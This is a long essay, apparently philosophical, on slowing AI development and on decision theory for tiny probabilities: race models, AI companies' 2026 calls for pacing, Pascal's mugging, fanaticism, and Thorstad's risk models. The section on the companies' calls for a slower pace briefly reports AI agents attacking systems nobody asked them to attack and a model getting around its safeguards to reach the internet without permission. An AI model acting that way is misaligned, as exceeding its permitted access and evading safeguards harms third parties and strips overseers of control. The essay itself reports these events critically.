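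This result generously assumes that a rival that spends nothing on safety would still use other people's safety work, which it might not. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuitions that lead people to race. The models undermine the common argument that once somebody else is racing, the only sensible response is to race too, but they cannot show which range of risk the world is in.

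### What happened after the essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity" in 2022. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new AI training runs. In an interview the next day, he said he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one and had assumed the idea had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. After two decades of work on the danger, he had misjudged how ordinary people would respond to a proposal to avoid it. He conceded that he might have been wrong, and said it would have been foolish not even to try to say what ought to be done.

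The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, changed its strategy for related reasons. It had worked mainly on the technical problem of aligning AI, and had put little hope in an international agreement because the difficulties were so obvious. MIRI (2024) explained that in 2023 it had begun to put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim was now an agreement between major governments to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project later.

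MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to prevent disaster, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Its hopes for technical research had fallen, while the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website that week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom. Comparing the plans' chances of success in this case favoured the more ambitious political one. MIRI changed its mind when it got evidence of how willing other people were to act, and it could have looked for that evidence earlier.

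One member of MIRI's staff, Lisa, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation within three years. A reader argued in the comments that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failures were poor evidence that the problem could not be solved. The reader worried that general hopelessness would put others off trying. Grace had made this complaint about politics, and it applies equally to the technical research that MIRI was moving away from, because an organisation that gives up on an approach may discourage the people who could have made it work.

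One later reviewer of Grace's essay guessed that it had been very influential, recalling a large shift towards slowing AI around the time it appeared. But the reviewer disliked that campaigners had then gained ground with complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, many of which would also count against a great deal of useful technology. If the reviewer is right, slowing AI became more popular partly for other reasons than the essay's. That support may help to get a law passed, but the law might address the wrong danger.

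Grace (2026) pressed the point harder in *An easy coordination problem?*, naming four people who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk and yet appear unable to leave the race: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asked whether a pause would really fail to happen if these four discussed it and decided they wanted one. She accepted that they would also need the leader of China, but asked what stopped them from approaching him. Her questions do not prove that he would agree, or that anyone could check whether the others were keeping their word. But the head of a leading AI company who predicts that the companies will not coordinate is partly predicting their own behaviour.

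### The companies ask for a slower pace

That September, one of the four, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

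Altman said he agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that employees also wanted a slowdown.

Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external audits and oversight by company boards. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord was voluntary and contained no penalties. Eleven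 weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

The companies did take some steps of their own. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

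In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for legislation including speed limits. He wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the US government to have the power to block training or release. On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, growing public concern and large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely.

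These statements give the players in Grace's game a little of the assurance they need about each other. But promises help only if rivals can check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company kept releasing products while it was calling for restraint. In June, Anthropic had promised to slow down if every rival did the same. The blogger said the company would never have to keep this pledge, because one of its rivals would always refuse. Conditional pledges can rescue the campaign of 1,000 because it needs only half of them, whereas a pledge that depends on every company lets any one of them block the slowdown.

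Some of the new proposals address this weakness. Embedded evaluators could report whether a company had kept its promises. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to compress text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve, though he thought the measure had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

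Many pessimists in 2022 assumed that the people running AI companies would treat any call for slower progress as an attack. Within four years, several of those people were calling for slower progress themselves, and two companies said they had delayed training even though it put them at some disadvantage. Anyone who had refused to think about a slowdown because they expected nobody in power to consider it had made a bad forecast.

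The evidence that pessimism itself delayed the change is much weaker. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He changed his mind after AI began to accelerate its own development and the agents' attack showed what could go wrong. An earlier campaign could not have caused those events, but it might have prepared for them. MIRI had argued in 2024 that unsuccessful policy work could lay the foundations for action after a serious but survivable disaster. It is hard to tell whether that happened here, because we can't know how the years after 2022 would have gone without the essay and the campaigns that followed it.

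These events also don't show that a slowdown large enough to matter is feasible. The delay lasted only six weeks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic during that time. The two governments whose agreement matters most had responded badly in September, though Amodei has since welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

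Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he dismissed the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. Grace could make the same criticism of his belief that a pause is infeasible, since the head of a leading AI company makes a pause less likely by ruling it out. But he also thinks a pause would be a mistake, and that judgment does not depend on anyone's forecast of whether one will happen.

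### Reasons not to try

Some people object to slowing AI because they think it would make things worse even if it succeeded. If they are right, showing that people could slow AI is no argument for trying.

The usual worry is that a slowdown would restrain the wrong people. Campaigners have the most influence over developers who already care about safety, and in countries where they can speak freely. If only those developers slow down, the less careful ones catch up. Anthropic's Dario Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a disadvantage. Both companies therefore want common rules. Campaigners also have reason to be careful about what they ask for, because a rule that binds three cautious companies and misses a reckless fourth could raise the overall risk.

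A delay could also cause problems later. If a rule stops companies from training larger models while chips and methods keep improving, progress may jump suddenly when the rule ends. Grace took seriously the related argument that safety research is more useful when AI is more advanced, so a limited amount of delay would be better used later. Amodei's position in 2026 is similar, as he opposed using up the delay in 2023 and wants to use some of it now. People who pushed for an early pause had to assume either that the opportunity would not run out or that no later one would come.

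A failed attempt can also do harm. Grace quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because nearly everyone likes scientific progress, and thought the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Safety advocates could then have lost the goodwill of people whose daily decisions affect how safe AI is. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that many of them already took the risk seriously. She also objected to the word "we" in these discussions, because even if campaigning would damage safety researchers' friendships, somebody without those friendships could do it.

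In 2026 some AI workers were themselves asking for a slowdown, which fits her view of researchers better than Byrnes's. But Byrnes was more accurate about politics. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A campaign led by the biggest companies invites that suspicion, whatever their motives.

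Finally, campaigning for a slowdown takes time from other work. A researcher who is good at alignment and bad at politics would probably waste time by switching. This is a sound reason for that researcher to stay out of politics, but it is easily mistaken for a reason for everyone to stay out. If everyone who considers the problem is a technical researcher with better things to do, each can correctly decide against politics, and the political work will go undone until somebody recruits different people.

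### The institutional critique

Critics had already accused effective altruism of a similar mistake about politics in general. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), an influential review of William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued that the movement neglects the deep sources of misery, such as war, debt and the exploitation of labour. She also argued that it treats the individual, rather than the community, the class or the state, as the proper subject of moral thinking. People who ask what one more person can add will tend to leave the structure of society as it is.

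Srinivasan asked what the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be. Answering would require a probability and a value for a world unrecognisably different from this one, and nobody has either. She accepted that the principles of effective altruism do not rule out radical politics. Friedrich Engels worked for a Manchester mill and used the money to support Karl Marx, much as the movement advises people to earn money in order to give it away. But she complained that people who rely on expected-value calculations will seldom choose radical politics.

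The philosopher Brian Berkey replied in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018) that the objection could mean one of two things. Critics might mean that people should work for institutional change even when they could do more good in another way. That is hard to defend, because people in need would have to accept less help for the sake of a preferred method. Or critics might mean that institutional change would do the most good and that effective altruists have failed to see it. This may well be true, but then effective altruists should change what they work on to follow their own principles. Berkey concluded that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments.

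Effective altruists' later work gives Berkey some support. Coefficient Giving's grants to campaigns for looser zoning laws and against caging hens were attempts to change institutions, and so is the campaign for limits on AI. But these reforms have a fairly clear goal and a recognisable opponent. They are very different from the kind of change Srinivasan had in mind, whose effects are so uncertain that it might do great harm.

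Berkey's dilemma also leaves the case of the 1,000 volunteers unresolved. Each of them could follow the principles perfectly, see correctly that joining alone would achieve nothing, and do some smaller good instead. Yet together they would lose a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe. The critic can say that this was the point of Srinivasan's complaint about the individual. Berkey can answer that somebody should then organise the others, since organising would do the most good.

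That answer is strong for some people but of little use to others. A single volunteer with no following may be unable to persuade 499 strangers to join, and would then be right to look elsewhere. But a careers charity that advises thousands of people, or a foundation that can pay for a whole campaign, can ask what 500 people would achieve together and use polls and conditional pledges to find out whether they would join. If it instead scores the cause by what the next volunteer would add, publishing that score may discourage them from joining.

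## Are some chances too small to act on?

Some critics think expected value leads people to give up on hard causes, while others think it gives them no grounds to give up on any cause. If only the product of probability and value matters, no chance is too small to act on as long as the prize is big enough. A person could then spend a lifetime on something that will almost certainly fail, and let others die who could have been saved.

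### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that any chance of eternal happiness is worth betting on. In a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replaced the infinite reward with a finite threat. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a number of people with more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

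Yudkowsky's difficulty with the natural reply, that bigger threats are less believable, was that the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. On one well-known way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis becomes less likely only as its shortest description gets longer, and a short description can specify an enormous number. A person would laugh at the mugger, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would act on the calculation whatever the result. He did not recommend paying, and he left the puzzle open.

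Bostrom (2009) retold the case as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

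Pascal's mistake may be to accept the same probability for every promise, however large. Earlier in the dialogue he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will come back with 100 livres, and a much lower chance that he will come back with 20,000. If Pascal had kept lowering the probability at least as fast as the promises grew, no offer would have tempted him. He could also refuse because paying muggers attracts more of them. But neither defence helps with an honest research proposal that has a tiny chance of a very large benefit.

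### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives the example of a donor deciding which of two charities should receive $2,000. One would certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future, and the donation has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value.

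Fanaticism is the general view behind this verdict. It holds that for any sure good *v* and any probability *ε* above zero, however small, there is some finite prize *V* such that a chance *ε* of *V* is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value must agree, because *V* only has to be larger than *v*/*ε*. Most philosophers who discuss fanaticism find this implication embarrassing, but Wilkinson defends fanaticism with arguments that do not assume we should maximise expected value.

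He begins with a series of trades, an argument he credits to Nick Beckstead. Saving 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving vastly more lives with probability 0.999999² seems better still. After about 28 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a trillion. If every trade is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

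An opponent can refuse one of the trades, which Wilkinson admits may seem a minor drawback. He then asks what else the opponent must accept. Suppose that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving lives is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, however many lives it might save. It may still be better than saving one life for certain if it could save enough lives. In that case, multiplying the number of lives in both options by 1,000 reverses the ranking, although the two choices have the same structure and a life is worth the same in both.

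Alternatively, the opponent can hold that the long shot is not better than even the smallest sure good. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower probability, however many lives it saves, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

Wilkinson's last two arguments concern events that the choice cannot affect. If we judge choices by the total value of the world, that total includes the lives of ancient Egyptians, and nobody knows how well those lives went. He shows that some patterns of uncertainty about the past make the long shot better than the safe option, even by a very weak principle of rationality. People who reject fanaticism must therefore let their beliefs about ancient Egypt influence where they donate today.

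He then supposes that the uncertainty concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, and that years of digging would remove it. Opponents of fanaticism know that they would not prefer the long shot after the dig, whatever the dig found, yet they must prefer it now. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

All this conflicts with the intuition that nobody should let a person die for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of anything. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. These studies show that people ignore risks they should take seriously, but it is hard to see how any experiment could show that every small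 chance deserves attention.

Bradley Monton, who thinks people may ignore very small probabilities, objects that maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but a person lives only once. Wilkinson replies that in ethics the many choices of many people take the place of repetition, so even fanatical bets eventually succeed. This is a good answer for chances of one in a million, but not for far smaller ones. If 8 billion people each made a million bets at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the chance that even one of them won would still be below 1 in 10⁸⁴.

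### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use a series of trades to pose a dilemma with three possible responses. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. Each later offer again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

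If she was right to accept every trade, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. If she should have refused one, she is timid, because she turned down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. She can also reject transitivity by saying that each ticket was better than the one before but the last was not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the third option aside. Its best-known problem is that a person may prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. She might then pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what she started with, minus the fees.

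Recklessness causes problems beyond the deathbed case. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is better than any prize it can give. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore always swap their winnings for another go. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory, not only expected value, either allows gambles like this or violates an even more basic principle. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

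People also can't easily avoid recklessness by being unsure which theory of value is right. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who weigh theories by expected utility become reckless if they have even slight confidence in a reckless theory. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, propose ranking actions by their median rating across theories instead of the average, so that one theory's extreme numbers cannot determine the ranking.

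The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a general rule. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that formal decision theory is a tool people may stop using when it gives bad results, as it does when values are huge. Most people probably treat it this way already. But work on catastrophic risk involves both huge values and ordinary budgets, so anyone who follows this advice still has to decide whether the theory gives bad results in the case at hand.

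### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to be timid is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. The naturalist Buffon later put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, and Monton puts it at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Either threshold is high enough that Pascal would have ignored the mugger's promise and kept his wallet.

Whether a probability falls below a threshold depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a chemical plant has 100 valves, and the failure of any one would kill a million people. Each valve has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing this year, so the chance of a disaster is about 1 in 1,000. An engineer who applies Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 to the whole plant counts the risk as about 1,000 expected deaths. One who applies it to each valve separately ignores every valve and concludes that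 the plant is safe.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. Because all 100 failures are equally bad, their chances are added together, and the engineer with the list gets the same answer as the other engineer.

Tail discounting doesn't help if 100 contractors look after one valve each and consider only the risk their own valve adds, because all of them can decide that a repair is not worth the trouble. Petra Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* points out a similar mismatch between discounting for each person separately and discounting for the population. She uses it to defend discounting against a puzzle in population ethics, but it is a serious defect for anyone managing a shared risk.

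The threshold also causes problems. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) notes that people who exclude unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. Cibinel (2023) argues that any such precise rule leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

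### Limiting how good an outcome can be

Another way to be timid is to deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose no outcome can be more than a million times as good as saving one life. Then a 1 in 10 million chance of any outcome is at most a tenth as good as saving one life, and the mugger's offer should be refused. This approach keeps expected value and needs no threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

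But as the world gets closer to the limit, further improvements count for less. If many wonderful lives have already existed in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. Its citizens can give a modest benefit to everyone alive if the records are true, or the same benefit to a few people if the records are false. An upper limit on value was meant to stop people from chasing remote possibilities, but here it may make the second option better, because only a bad world has much room for improvement.

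A lower limit is even harder to believe in. It would mean that after enough suffering, more suffering hardly made things worse.

Risk aversion alone does not prevent fanaticism. In a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person gives less weight to good outcomes that are unlikely. If she squares the probability, for example, she treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion. A large enough prize still makes up for that, so the theory avoids fanaticism only if value also has a limit.

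### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney tries to avoid both the threshold and the limit by asking less of rational people. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 dominates a coin toss between 0 and 1. The gamble has a 2/3 chance of yielding at least 1, while the coin toss has a 1/2 chance, and only the gamble can yield 2. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational. Tarsney considers the view that rationality requires only that people avoid dominated options.

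Stochastic dominance looks far too weak as a rule for choosing between options. A 10% chance of saving 20 lives does not dominate saving one life for certain, because the sure option has a better chance of saving at least one life. However, someone who cares about the total value of the world should also count the value that the choice does not affect, and nobody knows how much that is.

Suppose a donor is unsure how many good lives there are elsewhere in the universe. The most likely number has a probability of 2.6%, and the probability falls by 5% with each life above or below it. Suppose also that the target is one life more than the most likely number. The sure option brings the total up to the target if the rest of the universe is exactly one life short, which has a 2.6% chance. The long shot does so if the rest of the universe is one to 20 lives short and the gamble succeeds, which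 has a 32.9% × 10%, or 3.3%, chance. The same calculation shows that the long shot also does better at every other target. It therefore dominates, and even a very cautious donor has to choose it.

The result depends on both the long shot's probability and its expected value. With this much uncertainty, a gamble with less than a 5% chance of success could not dominate saving a life for certain, however large the prize. More uncertainty about the universe would lower that threshold. Below the threshold, the donor may choose either option. Tarsney hopes this explains why people must accept ordinary risks but may refuse the mugger.

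Where the line falls in practice depends on how uncertain people ought to be. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues from doubts about the number of inhabited planets that the line is no higher than one in a billion, and probably much lower. Many long shots that seem optional would then be compulsory. Donors may also find it strange that their duties depend on their beliefs about distant planets, which is the same objection Wilkinson raises with ancient Egypt. Below the line, the theory offers little guidance. According to a summary of his later paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a middle position to people who dislike fanaticism. They can decline to rank the sure good against the long shot, which avoids the problems of insisting that the sure good is better.

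### Wanting to make a difference oneself

Many people avoid long shots because they want to be confident that they personally did some good, not because they have a theory about tiny probabilities. *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, by Greaves, MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, argues that this wish can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

Suppose 10,000 donors can each either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. A donor who gambles has a 99% chance of saving no one, so cautious donors all choose the certain option and together save 10,000 people. If they all gambled, about 100 would succeed and save about 20,000 people, and the chance of saving fewer than 10,000 would be less than one in a million. Each cautious donor avoids the risk of disappointment, but the group saves about 10,000 fewer people.

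The conflict can arise with only one donor. Suppose 10 people in a village will live if a coin lands heads, and none will live if it lands tails. A donor can change this so that 11 live if it lands tails and none live if it lands heads. The village would be better off, since it would have the same chance of a better result. But compared with what would have happened anyway, the donor is equally likely to cause 10 deaths or save 11 lives. A donor who is cautious about her own effect will refuse, and so choose a stochastically dominated option.

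Refusing may still be right because the donor would be taking a chance of life away from particular people. But that concern is about fairness or doing harm, and it doesn't apply to the 10,000 donors, who harm nobody by gambling. Their gambles are also independent, whereas efforts that each have a small chance of preventing a single catastrophe may all fail together.

### Risk aversion about how the world turns out

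A person can instead be cautious about how the world turns out, whoever is responsible. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that this kind of caution may count against preserving humanity, because a long future could be terrible. One might have expected a cautious person to put preventing extinction first.

Under Buchak's theory, a cautious person can rank extinction above survival even when survival has the higher expected value. Let extinction have a value of 0. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a good future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a dreadful one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 70 − 30, or 40. A cautious person starts from the worst outcome, −100, and adds the 200-point improvement weighted by the square of its probability, which is 0.49. The result is −100 + 98, or −2, which is slightly worse than extinction.

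The argument depends on a real chance of a future worse than no future, so people who think such futures very unlikely can dismiss it. For everyone else, the same numbers also support a more hopeful conclusion. If some effort raised the chance of a good future from 70% to 80%, the value of survival would rise from −2 to 28. A cautious person therefore has a strong reason to work on trajectory changes that make dreadful futures less likely.

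If survival would certainly be good, the effect of caution depends on the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds 1 point of expected value, but a cautious person who squares probabilities would count it as 1.6 points. Raising it from 5% to 6% also adds 1 point, but the cautious person would count it as only 0.11. The same attitude to risk would therefore make someone who thinks humanity will probably survive keener to help, and someone who thinks it is probably doomed much less keen.

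### How small the chances are in practice

After attending a conference of effective altruists, the journalist Dylan Matthews complained that people there had used Pascal's mugging to defend work on AI risk, telling him it was worth doing however small the chance of success. He doubted that anyone could tell a chance of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻⁵⁰. The essay *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers that being unsure of a probability is no reason to think it is that small, and that MIRI had rejected Pascal's mugging arguments years before.

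The essay quotes Rob Wiblin's comparison with political volunteering. He put the chance that one volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether volunteering is worthwhile, but he had never heard anyone dismiss it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says that people sometimes misapply the term to high-stakes cases regardless of the probability.

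Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for comparing causes show roughly how large the chances are. Dividing their expected lives per $100 by the number of future lives gives the reduction in risk per $100. The table scales this up to larger sums, assuming for simplicity that each dollar achieves as much as the last.

| Approximate reduction in the chance of catastrophe | $100 | $1 million | $1 billion |
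|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 3 quintillion | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 300 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1 in 5 quadrillion | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 500 million |
| Safety of advanced AI | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A small donor's chance of averting a catastrophe is tiny in every row. The 10⁻²⁰ in Bostrom's best-known calculation is about the reduction in extinction risk that $3 of asteroid detection would buy. Whether a whole field's chance is also tiny depends on the field. Even the complete asteroid search would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 300 billion, so the case for it as a way to protect the far future rests on a minute probability.

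The AI figure is much larger, and it assumes a starting risk of only 0.1%. Suppose the risk is instead 5%, the low end of the survey estimate that Grace cited, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Then $1 billion reduces the risk by 1 in 2,000, and $1 million reduces it by 1 in 2 million, which is within Wiblin's range for a campaign volunteer. However, this comparison relies on the assumed hundredth, a guess that nobody can check the way analysts check voting estimates against past elections.

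The table also shows how a threshold would affect donors. By Monton's standard, the chance that a $100 gift to pandemic preparedness makes a difference is too small to count, but the chance for a $1 million gift is large enough. If 10,000 people give $100 each, each of them would have to ignore the possible benefit, even though the same $1 million would be worth giving if it came from one person. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. This is easy to accept for the risks themselves, since a 5% chance of extinction is above any proposed threshold. For a single donor, it holds only if she may count her gift as part of what all the donors do together.

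Stochastic dominance handles divided efforts better. Wilkinson notes that for one family of heavy-tailed distributions, a long shot with a large enough prize dominates a sure good once the spread of the background uncertainty is at least the sure good divided by the long shot's probability. With $100, a donor can save 0.025 lives through bednets or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting an AI catastrophe, so the required spread is 25 billion lives. With $1 million, the donor can save 250 lives or take a 1-in-100-million chance, and the required spread is the same. Small and large donors therefore face the same threshold, and anyone unsure whether other planets are inhabited is probably uncertain about far more than 25 billion lives.

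## Does a grim or uncertain outlook weaken the case for acting?

The case for acting on a small chance of success depends on how much success would save. When Bostrom multiplied a tiny reduction in risk by 10¹⁶ future lives, he assumed that if humanity escapes one catastrophe, a long future will follow. But if every later century is as dangerous as this one, humanity probably won't last long whatever people do now. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk of catastrophe is therefore often a reason to do less about it, although people who believe the risk is high usually conclude the opposite.

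### When the danger never passes

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model that another philosopher, Toby Ord, devised. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century, including this one, carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

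With a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries. With a risk of 20%, it is worth only four.

Suppose some effort cuts this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* and doesn't change later risks. The chance of surviving this century then rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century's *v* and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The effort therefore gains *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

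| Risk in every century | Chance of survival added by a 10% cut | Value of surviving this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | 100*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.1*v* |

When the risk is 20% rather than 1%, the same proportional cut removes twenty times as much risk, but the future it protects is worth only a twentieth as much. So a higher estimate of the risk does not by itself make action more valuable. If an effort instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off the risk gains 1*v* when the risk is 1% and 0.05*v* when it is 20%.

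A tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous amount of good, and anyone who could cut the risk by 10% should probably do so. But if 10 billion people live in a century, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth only about a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*, far less than the astronomical figures Bostrom calculated.

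The pessimist's case for reducing risk is stronger if later centuries are more valuable, but it is still weak. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut gains 0.5*v* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number. At a risk of 0.2%, the gains are 50*v* and about 50,000*v*. Supposing that an action could lower the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. At a starting risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut gains about 0.56*v*, and a permanent 90% cut gains 45*v*.

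### The time of perils

The result changes if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, catastrophic risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. The later centuries are then worth 0.999*v*/0.001, or 999*v*, and this century adds another *v*. Cutting this century's risk by 10%, from 20% to 18%, gains 0.02 × 1,000*v*, or 20*v*, which is 200 times the gain under constant risk.

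Here, pessimism about this century strengthens the case for acting. If this century's risk were 1% instead of 20%, cutting it by 10% would gain only 1*v*. Anyone who argues that high risk makes prevention more valuable therefore has to be pessimistic about this century and optimistic about later ones.

Thorstad's formula shows that the risk also has to fall soon and by a large amount. In this example, the risk is 20% in each dangerous century, and the effort reduces only this century's risk, by 10%.

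| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 27*v* | 3*v* |

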